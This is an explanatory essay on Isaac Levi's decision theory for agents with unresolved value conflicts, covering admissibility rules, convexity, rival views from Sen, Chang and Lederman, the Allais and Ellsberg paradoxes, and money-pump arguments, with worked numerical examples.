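# Isaac Levi's Hard Choices: rational choice without complete preferences

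## Unresolved value conflict and incomplete preferences

Isaac Levi (1930–2018) was an American philosopher at Columbia University who wrote on decision theory, probability and the growth of knowledge. He worked in the pragmatist tradition of Charles Peirce and John Dewey, and held that the same principles of rational choice apply in science and in practical life.

Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices: Decision Making under Unresolved Conflict* (1986) is about agents who have to act before they have settled which of their values should prevail. Levi argued that agents often have to choose without having balanced their values, whereas decision theorists had mostly assumed that a single ranking of the options lies behind the competing values, so that the conflict can always be resolved. On his view, a rational act need only be "admissible", which means, roughly, best on at least one valuation that the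 agent has not ruled out. He applied this idea to moral dilemmas, scientific inference, decisions under uncertainty, and social choice, where a group has to act on the differing values of its members. In each case he tried to show how agents can often reduce a conflict, though they cannot always eliminate it.

Levi's motive for the book came from Dewey, who had asked how far people can inquire into values as scientists inquire into nature. In the *Preface* (1986), Levi described the book as first steps on that question. The opening chapter, *Moral Struggle* (1986), disputes a picture of Adam after the Fall in which he knows perfectly well what is good and lacks only the will to do it. If people were like this, moral problems would call for training and therapy rather than inquiry. Levi thought our knowledge of good and evil is as fragmentary and open to revision as our knowledge of nature.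 People may therefore have to make a decision before they finish inquiring into the values it depends on.

### What the orthodox view assumes

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences. Given two options, the agent may prefer the first, prefer the second, or be indifferent, meaning it values them equally. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Decision theorists value a gamble by its expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a gamble with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5.

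The main axioms of expected utility theory are completeness, transitivity and independence. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and that the same holds if one of the first two preferences is replaced by indifference. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. For instance, someone who prefers X to Y should prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent who satisfies these axioms and a technical continuity condition ranks gambles by their expected utility on some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are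 arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

On the orthodox view, a rational agent has a single ranking of everything it might choose and takes the option at the top. Ties are not a problem for this view. In *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*, Levi (2004) discussed Buridan's ass, the legendary animal that starves between two equally good meals, and pointed out that an agent in its position chooses a best option whichever meal it picks.

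Levi illustrates unranked options in *Hard Choices* with Jones, who owes Smith money and can repay in cash, repay by check, or not repay. If Jones accepts the obligation to repay debts, he must rank both ways of paying above not paying. But the obligation does not rank cash above check, check above cash, or the two as equals. Levi called this kind of obligation a value commitment, a term he also applied to professional duties, economic interests, political loyalties, personal projects and aesthetic values. Together, an agent's commitments rule out some ways of valuing the options. Those that remain are the agent's permissible utility functions, and there is rarely only one.

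Levi gave up the orthodox demand that an agent have exactly one permissible utility function, but he still required each permissible function to satisfy the requirements of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as he made explicit in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999).

### Two careers and a bonus

Suppose someone must choose between careers A and B and cannot decide whether to value them by how much they help others or by the creative work they allow. Each standard gives a permissible utility function. A third option, A+, is career A with a small bonus worth one point on either standard.

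| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| A+ | 11 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 |

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) gave a test for when such an agent prefers one option to another. The agent has what he called a categorical preference for X over Y if X ranks above Y on every permissible function. The agent therefore categorically prefers A+ to A, since A+ scores higher on both functions, by 11 to 10 and by 1 to 0. The agent has no categorical preference between A and B, because the functions rank them in opposite orders. The same is true of A+ and B, since A+ scores higher on the first function (11 to 0) but lower on the second (1 to 10).

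The agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked, with neither option preferred and no indifference between them. The bonus shows that A and B are such a pair. If the agent were indifferent between them, any improvement to A, however small, would make the agent prefer it to B. But the agent prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B. The agent would prefer an improved A to B only if the improvement raised A by more than ten points on the second function.

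### Suspense or uncertainty?

An orthodox decision theorist may accept the table but read it differently. Perhaps one of the two functions gives the true value of the careers and the agent does not know which. The agent should then treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about rain, assign a probability to each function being the true one, and calculate the expected value of each career.

Levi's objection starts from what this does to the agent's ranking. If the agent gives the first function a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, career A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, career B is worth 4, and A+ is worth 7, which is a complete ranking. At even odds, A and B tie at 5, but A+ is worth 6. At 0.45 for the first function, A+ and B tie at 5.5, but A is worth only 4.5. No assignment of probabilities leaves both comparisons with B open, as they were in the table. Measuring the second function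 in larger or smaller units changes which probability produces which ranking, but each probability still produces a single ranking. The agent therefore ends up with a third valuation, which does not express its hesitation between the first two.

Levi first made this argument about probability, where the logic is easier to see, and later extended it to values. Olsson (2006) quotes the earlier version in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*. Suppose, for contradiction, that having a degree of belief *r* in a hypothesis is the same as believing that its objective probability is *r*. Someone is undecided whether that objective probability is 0.4 or 0.6. If they give probability *y* to its being 0.4, their degree of belief in the hypothesis must be 0.4*y* + 0.6(1 − *y*), which lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 unless *y* is 0 or 1. By the supposition, they therefore believe that the objective probability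 is neither 0.4 nor 0.6, so they were never undecided between the two.

Doubt about ordinary facts has no such consequence. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) describes two people whose beliefs cannot both be true. For the sake of discussion, each retreats to the common ground that one or the other of them is right. That common ground contains no third possibility, and the two people can attach probabilities to the possibilities it does contain. When they disagree about probability judgments themselves, these two conditions cannot both hold, because attaching probabilities to the rival judgments creates a third judgment, a weighted average of the two. Levi concluded that such judgments are neither true nor false, and that similar considerations apply to valuations. He did not claim the whole argument as his own, since Frank Ramsey had already denied that degrees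 of belief have truth values and Leonard Savage had sketched the averaging step.

Levi was speaking here of attitudes, which he distinguished from reports about attitudes. The report that a person values career A at 10 is true or false, but the valuing itself is neither. An agent therefore doesn't risk being mistaken by resolving a conflict between its values. Levi made the same point about probabilities in a reply to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. An agent may later reject a distribution it once found permissible without risking error, because the distribution was never possibly true.

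Levi makes a good case that valuing something is a different state from believing that it has a certain value. Someone who thinks there are facts about value can accept this. They might be 60 per cent confident that service is what matters and not believe that the true value of career A is 6, yet still think that 6 is the number they should act on. A gambler with a coin of unknown bias reasons in the same way and makes no mistake. Levi's calculation shows that this person is no longer in suspense about how to choose, but not that they ought to have stayed in suspense.

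Levi needs a further premise for that, which Olsson identifies as Peirce's injunction against placing roadblocks in the path of inquiry. Two parties who disagree must always be able to retreat to a position that begs no question against either, and no such position would exist between rival valuations if valuations could be true or false. The premise is attractive where the parties have no basis for odds of 60 to 40, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a rational agent must always have some odds.

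### Indeterminate and imprecise values

A more modest view allows a set of utility functions without giving up completeness. Because people know their own minds imperfectly, an agent might have one exact valuation and be unable to say what it is, just as a table has an exact length that a tape measure gives only to the nearest millimetre.

Levi called this imprecision and distinguished it from indeterminacy, which was his subject. In the 1985 paper he borrowed the statistician I. J. Good's metaphor of an agent's state of mind as a black box. If the agent's values are imprecise, the box holds a single function, and the set of functions is a list of guesses about which one it is. Indeterminate values mean that the box itself holds several functions, and the agent may know this very well. Levi wrote that refusing to make a determinate judgment can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that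 the evidence does not warrant one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* features this remark, which is about probability, prominently in its account of his motives. He added that indeterminacy has nothing to do with human frailty. In his view, failures of memory, calculation and self-knowledge make it hard to meet any standard of rationality, including his own, and even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes have indeterminate probabilities.

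Imprecise and indeterminate values also permit different choices between the careers. Suppose the agent takes B when offered B or A+, and on a separate occasion takes A when offered A or B. The first choice makes sense under a fixed weighting of the two standards only if the weight on the first function is at most 0.45, and the second only if that weight is at least 0.5. An agent whose values are merely imprecise has one fixed but unknown weighting, so at least one of its choices was a mistake, even if nobody can tell which. An agent whose values are indeterminate has made no mistake in either choice, because B is best on one permissible function in the first case and A is best on another in the second. Levi saw "not the slightest obligation" to stick to one function across separate decision problems. He limited this claim to problems that really are separate. An agent that faces such choices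 in sequence risks a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves it with something it likes less than what it had.

### Rival diagnoses

Other philosophers accept that a small bonus need not settle a hard choice but explain this differently. They usually call the phenomenon incommensurability, which Andersson and Herlitz define as the impossibility of determining how two options relate in terms of the conventional comparative relations "better", "worse" and "equally good".

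Ruth Chang proposes that two careers may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such careers "on a par", and treats parity as a fourth positive relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Part of her case starts with a version of career B so poor that career A is plainly better. A series of small improvements then turns this version into the B of the original choice. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so A and the original B must be comparable too.

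In Levi's framework, a small improvement can leave two ranked options unranked. Suppose the poor version of B is worth 0 on the first function and −1 on the second. Career A, at 10 and 0, beats it on both. If the poor career gains two points on the second function, it beats A there, and the pair becomes unranked. The functions now disagree, but each still compares the two careers, so they have not become incomparable in any alarming sense. Levi can therefore account for Chang's pattern without a fourth relation. Chang can fairly reply that "suspense" describes a mind not yet made up, whereas two careers might be on a par for someone who has finished thinking about them. Levi can accommodate such a person too, since he allowed that some conflicts are never eliminated. But he would be describing that person's commitments, while Chang would be describing a fact about the careers. Which description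 is right depends on whether there are such facts, and the effect of a small improvement cannot settle that.

On another view, the word "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so in hard cases it is indeterminate whether A is better than B. Each acceptable way of making the word precise still gives a complete ranking. John Broome has been the leading defender of this view, and he also reviewed Levi's book in *Economics and Philosophy* (Broome 1992).

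The vagueness view is formally very close to Levi's, since the ways of making "better" precise could be the same functions that appear in the table. How far he can answer it depends on the theory of vagueness behind it. Some philosophers think that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. On their theory, one ranking of the careers is correct but hidden, as with the black box, so the averaging argument still applies. Others think that there is no hidden boundary, and that a statement is true only if it is true on every way of making the vague word precise. They count it as true that one of the careers is at least as good as the other, but deny that this is true of either career in particular. The averaging argument does not apply to their view, because they recognize no unknown fact to which the agent could assign a probability. Levi still disagrees with them about whether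 a valuation can be true at all. That disagreement matters little to the person choosing a career, who on either account has to decide with two functions and no way to rank A against B.

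## Levi's rule of admissible choice

Someone who cannot rank career A against career B still has to choose. Levi adapts the orthodox rule of choosing a best option by applying it to the permissible utility functions one at a time. An option is V-admissible if it is best among those available according to at least one permissible utility function, and a rational agent must choose a V-admissible option.

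In a choice among A, A+ and B, both A+ and B are V-admissible, because A+ is best on the first function, with 11 points, and B is best on the second, with 10. A is not V-admissible, because A+ scores higher on both. If the agent had ruled out the second function, only A+ would be V-admissible, and Levi's rule would permit the same choice as ordinary maximization. The two rules agree whenever an agent has exactly one permissible function, so ordinary maximization is a special case of Levi's rule.

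An agent may also be undecided about probabilities. An option is E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility under at least one permissible pair of a probability function and a utility function.

Levi also required convexity for both probability functions and utility functions, meaning that if two functions are permissible, every weighted average of them is too. This is consistent with his objection to averaging, which was to replacing the conflicting functions with a single average. Convexity keeps those functions and adds all the averages between them, so the agent has more valuations to consider and has not settled on any of them.

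### When a compromise is admissible

Levi illustrated the effect of convexity with two leaders, George and Tony, who must decide together what to do about a war. George thinks it best to stay the course and worst to cut and run. Tony thinks the opposite, and both rank a phased withdrawal in between. They agree on how good each possible outcome would be but not on how likely it is, so they assign the options different expected utilities. Levi measured these on a scale from 0 for each leader's worst option to 1 for his best.

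| Option | George | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the Course | 1 | 0 |
| Phased Withdrawal | x | y |
| Cut and Run | 0 | 1 |

If the two leaders deliberate from common ground, they treat both columns and every weighted average of them as permissible. If George's column has weight w and Tony's has weight 1 − w, Stay the Course is worth w, Cut and Run 1 − w, and Phased Withdrawal wx + (1 − w)y.

Suppose that x and y are both 0.4. Phased Withdrawal, the compromise, is then worth 0.4 at every weight, while one of the other two options is always worth at least 0.5. Phased Withdrawal is never best, so Levi's rule forbids it. If x and y are both 0.6, Phased Withdrawal is worth 0.6 at every weight. At equal weights the other two options are worth only 0.5 each, so Phased Withdrawal is best there and the rule permits it.

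Phased Withdrawal is admissible if and only if x + y is at least 1. If the sum is at least 1, the compromise is worth at least 0.5 at equal weights, which is at least as much as either alternative. If the sum is less than 1, some number m lies above x and below 1 − y. A lottery that yields Stay the Course with probability m and Cut and Run otherwise is worth m to George, which is more than x, and 1 − m to Tony, which is more than y, so it beats the compromise at every weight. A lottery is never worth more than the better of its two prizes, so at every weight one of the two extreme options also beats the compromise.

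Levi instead held that an option is excluded if and only if it is "second worst", meaning that both parties place it closer to their worst option than to their best, so that x and y are both below 0.5. This condition is sufficient, since two numbers below 0.5 add up to less than 1, but it is not necessary. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.1, George places the compromise closer to his best option, but it is still excluded because the sum is 0.7. A lottery with a 75 per cent chance of Stay the Course gives George 0.75 and Tony 0.25, which is better for both.

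This matters a little for Levi's defence of convexity, because he argued in its favour that it excludes second-worst options. The rule excludes a compromise when both parties would do better with some lottery between the extremes, which is a slightly different criterion but has a clear rationale. Levi's other argument is unaffected. A weighted average preserves every comparison on which the two parties agree, including comparisons of lotteries, so what they agree on gives them no reason to rule it out.

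### Choosing among admissible options

When several options are admissible, Levi allowed the agent to use secondary criteria to choose, but only among these options. The agent may consult a value it had set aside, such as salary when choosing a career, or it may seek security by preferring the option with the least bad worst case.

An example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* shows that the order of the tests matters. One bet pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and a safe option pays 0.4 in both. The agent's permissible probabilities for each state run from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent who looked first at security would take the safe option, because its expected utility is always 0.4, while that of each bet can be as low as 0.25. Levi's rule excludes the safe option first, because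 under every permissible probability at least one bet has an expected utility of 0.5 or more. Security could then help only in choosing between the bets, for instance if one of them paid 0.1 instead of 0 in its bad state.

### Sen's alternative

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a more permissive rule, which lets an agent choose any maximal option. An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. Phased Withdrawal is maximal for any x and y between 0 and 1, because George prefers it to Cut and Run and Tony prefers it to Stay the Course. Sen's rule therefore permits Phased Withdrawal when x and y are 0.4 and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.6 and 0.1.

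Sen's rule needs only pairwise comparisons, which are not enough to determine Levi's verdicts. Levi's rule permits both options in a choice between any two of the three, whether the compromise is worth 0.4 or 0.6 to each leader, but its verdicts on all three together differ between those two cases.

For this reason Levi's rule violates two conditions that economists have often imposed on consistent choice. Condition β requires that if two options are both permissible in a set, then in any larger set containing it either both are permissible or neither is. With the compromise, Phased Withdrawal, at 0.4, Levi's rule permits both it and Stay the Course when they are the only options, but when Cut and Run is added, the rule permits Stay the Course and forbids Phased Withdrawal. Condition γ requires that an option permissible in each of two sets be permissible when the sets are combined. Phased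 Withdrawal is permissible against Stay the Course alone and against Cut and Run alone, but not against both together.

Sen's rule also violates β. It permits both careers when the choice is between A and B, but when A+ becomes available it forbids A and still permits B. Unlike Levi's rule, it satisfies γ, because an option that nothing beats in either of two sets cannot be beaten in the two combined. Levi accepted his rule's violations, and the rule explains them. The compromise is better than Stay the Course if Tony's view has enough weight, and better than Cut and Run if George's does, but no single weighting makes it best when all three options are available.

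Sen defended his rule by arguing that good reasoning can leave two options unranked. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) described a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as he can and still not rank the two, yet he has reason enough to prevent either one. Sen read the story of Buridan's ass in the same way. The ass could not tell which haystack was better, but either was better than starving, and it died because it insisted on finding a best option.

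Levi's rule permits the same choices as Sen's in both stories. The two rules differ only on options that are unranked against each of the others but never best, such as the compromise at 0.4. Sen's examples contain no such option, so they support his view over the orthodox one but not over Levi's.

Levi replied that Sen had weakened the standards of rationality too far. He agreed that standards should be as weak as possible, so that people who disagree can share them, but thought that permitting a second-worst option was "an intolerable abandonment of standards altogether". This mostly restates the disagreement. The lottery provides a better argument. An even coin toss between the two extremes is worth 0.5 to each leader, so both prefer it to a compromise worth 0.4. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that verdicts under Sen's rule depend on whether such lotteries are among the options. Here,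 the rule permits the compromise unless a coin toss is also offered. A defender of Sen can answer that after the toss the leaders will have either Stay the Course or Cut and Run, neither of which they jointly prefer to the compromise.

Akshath Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, makes a different objection to Sen's rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner in a Nazi camp must choose which of her two children will live. Neither option is worse than the other, so under Sen's rule she can justifiably choose either. Jitendranath defines a hard choice as one in which no option is rationally justified, and finds it incredible that Sophie's choice would not count as hard.

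Jitendranath adds a formal argument from a principle about enlarging a set of options. If a set does not present a hard choice, and neither does the choice between a new option and whatever the agent would select from the set, then adding the new option does not create a hard choice. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis, and who can decide between tuberculosis and COVID-19, should still be able to make a diagnosis when COVID-19 is added to the list. Under Sen's rule, no pair presents a hard choice, because at least one of any two options is maximal. Adding options one at a time then shows that no finite set presents a hard choice, and Jitendranath concludes that Sen's rule should be rejected.

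This gives Levi no advantage over Sen. Jitendranath leaves Levi's rule aside because it relies on numerical utilities and convexity. But that rule also permits Sophie to save either child, provided that each option is best on some valuation she has not ruled out. In any finite set of options, at least one is best on a given valuation, so the rule always permits at least one of them. Levi would have to say, as Sen can, that Sophie's choice is hard because her values do not settle it, and that she does not act irrationally whichever child she saves.

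### An objection to convexity

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept that a rational agent must choose an E-admissible option but reject convexity. In their example, two medical experts give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 that a patient has an allergy, and 0.2 and 0.8 that it is sunny. Both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. One treatment works only if the patient is allergic and another only if the patient is not. A third plan is to choose the treatment according to the weather, for a small fee. On either expert's probabilities, the better treatment is worth 0.6 and the weather plan 0.55, so neither expert would choose the plan. But convexity also permits the equal average of their probabilities, on which sunshine raises the probability of allergy from 0.5 to 0.56. On that average, each treatment is worth 0.5 and the plan is still worth 0.55, so convexity makes it admissible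 to pay to use information that both experts consider irrelevant.

Levi replied to a related result of theirs. When parties differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only averages of their expected utilities that preserve every preference they share are those that give all the weight to one party. Levi accepted this and applied convexity to probabilities and utilities separately, pairing every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function. He did so because he thought probabilities should depend on evidence, so a conflict of values should not change them. More generally, he held that convexity keeps agents open-minded by forbidding them to rule out the averages. That is a weak answer to the medical example, because both experts had already ruled out a connection that averaging brings back.

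### Gambles on unranked prizes

Levi's rule has a consequence for gambles that does not depend on convexity. Let B+ be career B with the same one-point bonus as A+, so it is worth 1 on the first function and 11 on the second. A fair coin decides the prize in each of two gambles.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
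| With bonus | A+ | B+ | 6 | 6 |
| Without bonus | B | A | 5 | 5 |

The gamble with the bonus is worth 6 on each function, since 11 and 1 average to 6, and the other gamble is worth 5. Levi's rule therefore requires the agent to choose the first. But the agent will get A+ instead of B if the coin lands heads, and B+ instead of A if it lands tails. It prefers neither A+ to B nor B+ to A, so it knows before the toss that it will not prefer what it gets to what it gave up.

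In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Miriam Schoenfield (2014) argues that no rule should require the agent to choose the gamble with the bonus. She imagines a donor deciding between a meal programme and a school arts programme. Neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. By driving east, the donor could also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every permissible function favours driving east, but the donor is certain that the result will be no better than if they drove west. Schoenfield holds that someone who is certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other may take either. In her view, expected value matters only as a guide to value, and following it here makes a fetish of it.

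Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a similar principle in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They hold that an option is permissible if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They argue against a rule proposed by the philosopher Caspar Hare, which permits an option if it maximizes expected utility on some way of completing the agent's preferences. Hare's rule is close enough to Levi's that the objection applies to both.

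The best reply is to swap the prizes of the gamble without the bonus, so that it pays A on heads and B on tails. The gamble with the bonus now pays the same prize plus the bonus however the coin lands, and everyone agrees that the agent must choose it. But the swap has not changed the chance of any prize. An agent who may refuse the bonus before the swap and must take it afterwards is therefore treating the assignment of prizes to the sides of a fair coin as important. Bales and colleagues accept this consequence because they think the comparison within each state is what matters, but it is a serious drawback for an agent who cares only about the prizes.

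### Lederman's puzzle

This reply does not answer a puzzle in Harvey Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023). Mira collects marbles and matchsticks and always wants more of each, but she cannot rank some exchanges between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. A coin toss between the two trades would give her, on average, one more marble and one more matchstick. The puzzle is whether she should prefer the toss to what she has.

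Every permissible function that values both goods at a constant positive rate ranks the toss above what Mira has. But she does not prefer either of its prizes to what she has, and swapping which side of the coin yields which prize does not change this. The toss therefore violates a principle that Lederman (2023) calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*: if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The career gamble satisfies the principle because the agent prefers A+ to A, even though those prizes come up on different sides of the coin.

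Lederman proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and Independence. The proof assumes that Mira is indifferent between a gamble on one good alone and its average result. She is then indifferent between keeping what she has and a fair coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks, and the same is true of a toss for four marbles. By Independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and rolling a fair four-sided die where each side gives a different one of these four results.

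The die can be improved by also giving Mira four marbles when it costs her four matchsticks, and four matchsticks when it costs her four marbles. She must prefer the improved die to what she has. Two of its faces now give her four marbles, one at a cost of four matchsticks and the other at no cost, which averages to four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two faces average to four matchsticks for two marbles. By Independence again, she is indifferent between the improved die and the coin toss between the two exchanges. So she must prefer the toss to what she has, which Negative Dominance forbids. Lederman shows that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions, including some that allow Mira to be averse to risk.

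A defender of Levi has to give something up. Giving up convexity would not help, because Mira's original functions already agree on the toss. The defender could give up Independence, and Lederman constructs a consistent theory that does so, keeps Negative Dominance, and still requires taking the bonus in the career gamble. But this would abandon the core of Levi's framework, since he required every permissible function to value gambles by their expected utility, and preferences based on the agreement of such functions always satisfy Independence. The defender could instead let the agent use a different permissible function in each state of the world, an option Hare described and rejected. Lederman shows that Mira could then refuse an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one, with no marbles at stake.

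Levi has good reason to reject the remaining principle, Negative Dominance. Lederman asks what could explain a preference for a gamble if not a preference for one of its prizes. In Levi's framework, each permissible function ranks at least one of the two exchanges above what Mira has, but neither exchange ranks above it on all of them. So she can have a reason to prefer the toss on every valuation she has not ruled out, without preferring either prize. Because no permissible function ranks what she has highest, Levi's rule also forbids her to keep it when both exchanges are on offer. Lederman grants that this makes the preference for the toss reasonable but finds the prohibition implausible, because Mira may keep what she has when offered either exchange alone. His objection is that Levi's rule violates γ. The leaders' compromise at 0.4 raises the same issue, since both leaders prefer a coin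 toss between the extremes to the compromise, although they do not jointly prefer either extreme to it.

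## Risky choices, sequences of choices and money pumps

Two well-known problems about gambles, one from the economist Maurice Allais and a later one from Daniel Ellsberg, seem to count against expected utility theory, because many sensible people answer them in ways that fit no single pair of a probability function and a utility function. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a version of Ellsberg's problem with two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the proportion in the second is not given. One ball will be drawn from each urn. One ticket pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red, another if the ball from the second is red, and a third if the ball from the second is black. Many people prefer the first ticket to each of the others.

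These preferences violate Independence. A coin toss that decides between the red and black tickets on the unknown urn gives an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so it should be exactly as good as the known ticket. But by Independence, replacing the red ticket in the toss with the known ticket is an improvement, and so is then replacing the black one. Both outcomes of the toss are now the known ticket, so the known ticket must be better than the original toss.

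In Allais's problem, all the probabilities are known. Wlodek Rabinowicz (1995) gives a compact version in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each, so by Independence the preference should not change.

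The usual way to accommodate these answers is to give up Independence. Seidenfeld (1988) pointed out in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* that the case for doing so assumes that choices reveal preferences. Levi rejected that assumption, and in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (1986) he gave up completeness instead.

In Ellsberg's problem, suppose that every probability of red in the unknown urn is permissible. The known ticket has an expected value of $50. The red ticket on the unknown urn has an expected value anywhere from $0 to $100, and the black ticket's is $100 minus the red ticket's. When the probability of red is one half, all three tickets have an expected value of $50, so all three are E-admissible. The agent can then use security as a secondary criterion. The known ticket's expected value is never below $50, while that of each of the others can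 be as low as $0, so the agent takes the known ticket. The agent does not prefer that ticket to the others, so the choice does not violate Independence.

In Allais's problem, the agent can be undecided about the value of money. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $5 million has utility 1, the certain million is better than the gamble when its utility is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The threshold is the same in the second choice. If the agent's permissible utility functions assign the million a utility anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, both options are admissible in each choice. An agent that compares worst outcomes will take the certain million in the first choice. In the second, either gamble may pay nothing, so the worst outcomes are equal and the agent may choose the gamble with the larger prize.

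This works, but it needs a different test of security for each problem. Comparing worst outcomes does not separate Ellsberg's tickets, since any of them may pay nothing. Comparing lowest expected utilities wrongly favours the gamble in Allais's first choice, because the million can be worth as little as 0.85 and the gamble is always worth 0.91. Katie Steele noted a related gap in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007). Indeterminate probabilities make the usual answers to Ellsberg's problem permissible, but they do not by themselves explain why people settle on those answers in particular.

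Patrick Maher criticized Levi's treatment of both problems in 1989. *On The Descriptive Adequacy of Levi's Decision Theory* (Maher and Kashima 1991) examined how well the theory describes people. Levi published replies to both. He had offered the theory as an account of ideal rationality, so a poor fit with behaviour would not refute it, but it would weaken the suggestion that people who give the usual answers are reasoning as he recommends.

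Levi's rule could conflict with aversion to unknown probabilities if Ellsberg's problem is changed slightly. Suppose the tickets on the unknown urn pay $101. At every probability, at least one of them is worth $50.50 or more, so Levi's rule forbids the known ticket when all three are on offer. Someone who dislikes the unknown urn might well give up a dollar to avoid it. Levi has a good answer, which is that this person could toss a coin to choose between the two $101 tickets and have an even chance of winning. But then his theory allows aversion to unknown probabilities only when it costs nothing in the three-way choice.

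### Swapping careers

The freedom to choose any V-admissible option can also leave Levi's agent worse off when choices come in sequence. Suppose the agent from the career example has A+, and someone offers to exchange it for B. Both are V-admissible, so the agent may accept. If someone then offers A for B, the agent may accept again. It then has A, worth 10 and 0 on its two functions, instead of A+, worth 11 and 1.

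Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In the standard case, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays for a series of exchanges that returns it to where it started, because at every step it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. The career chooser has no such preference at either step, and Levi's rule permits both exchanges but requires neither.

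Foresight gives the agent some protection. If the agent knows that it would accept the second exchange, the first amounts to trading A+ for A, which the rule forbids. If it doesn't know, let *q* be the probability that it would go on to take A. On the second function, accepting the first exchange is worth 10(1 − *q*), and keeping A+ is worth 1. The rule allows the agent to accept unless *q* is above 0.9, so it permits an agent to knowingly run a serious risk of ending up with A.

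The pump also depends on how the agent treats its earlier choices. Under Levi's rule, the agent compares only A and B at the second exchange, because A+ is no longer available. An agent that remembered giving up A+ and counted this as a reason against A would refuse the exchange. An agent would also refuse if it took its choice of B to settle the conflict in favour of the second function, on which A is worth nothing. But Levi did not think that choosing an admissible option settles the conflict.

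A secondary criterion can turn this permission into a requirement. Suppose the bonus in A+ is a project fund that the employer pays for by cutting the salary. A pays $60,000, B pays $55,000 and A+ pays $50,000. The agent uses salary only to choose among admissible options. It will then take B over A+ and A over B, both for the salary, and A+ over A because A+ is better on both functions. Its choices form a cycle, although its preferences do not. If the agent looks ahead, it still avoids the two exchanges above because it knows it would end up with A and so keeps A+, but a more determined trader can get around this.

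### Giving up Independence or giving up completeness

Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that agents who drop Independence but keep a complete ranking are incoherent in sequential choice in a way that Levi's agents are not. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with a decision tree adapted from Seidenfeld's, using the Allais prizes. The agent first goes up or down. Then a chance event E, which has a probability of 11 per cent, either happens or does not. If it happens, the agent chooses again.

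| Plan | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then the certain prize | $1 million | Nothing |
| Up, then the gamble | 10/11 chance of $5 million | Nothing |
| Down, then the gamble | 10/11 chance of $5 million, less $10 | A loss of $10 |

Another plan is to go down and then decline the gamble, which only loses $10. At the start, someone with the usual Allais preferences likes the second plan best, because it gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. But if E happened, they would take the certain million. An agent with foresight uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last choice, reasons back from there, and sees that it would not carry out the second plan. Of the other plans it prefers the third, so it goes down and pays $10 for prospects that the second plan offers for free.

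That is awkward, but Seidenfeld considered the agent incoherent for a different reason. Its first move can change when one of its later options is replaced by another that it values equally. Suppose the gamble at the end of the lower branch is replaced by a sum of money that the agent likes exactly as much. The sum must be below $1 million, since the agent prefers a certain million to the gamble. If the sum is $800,000, with the $10 still deducted, going down offers an 11 per cent chance of about $800,000, while going up offers an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The agent now goes up instead of down.

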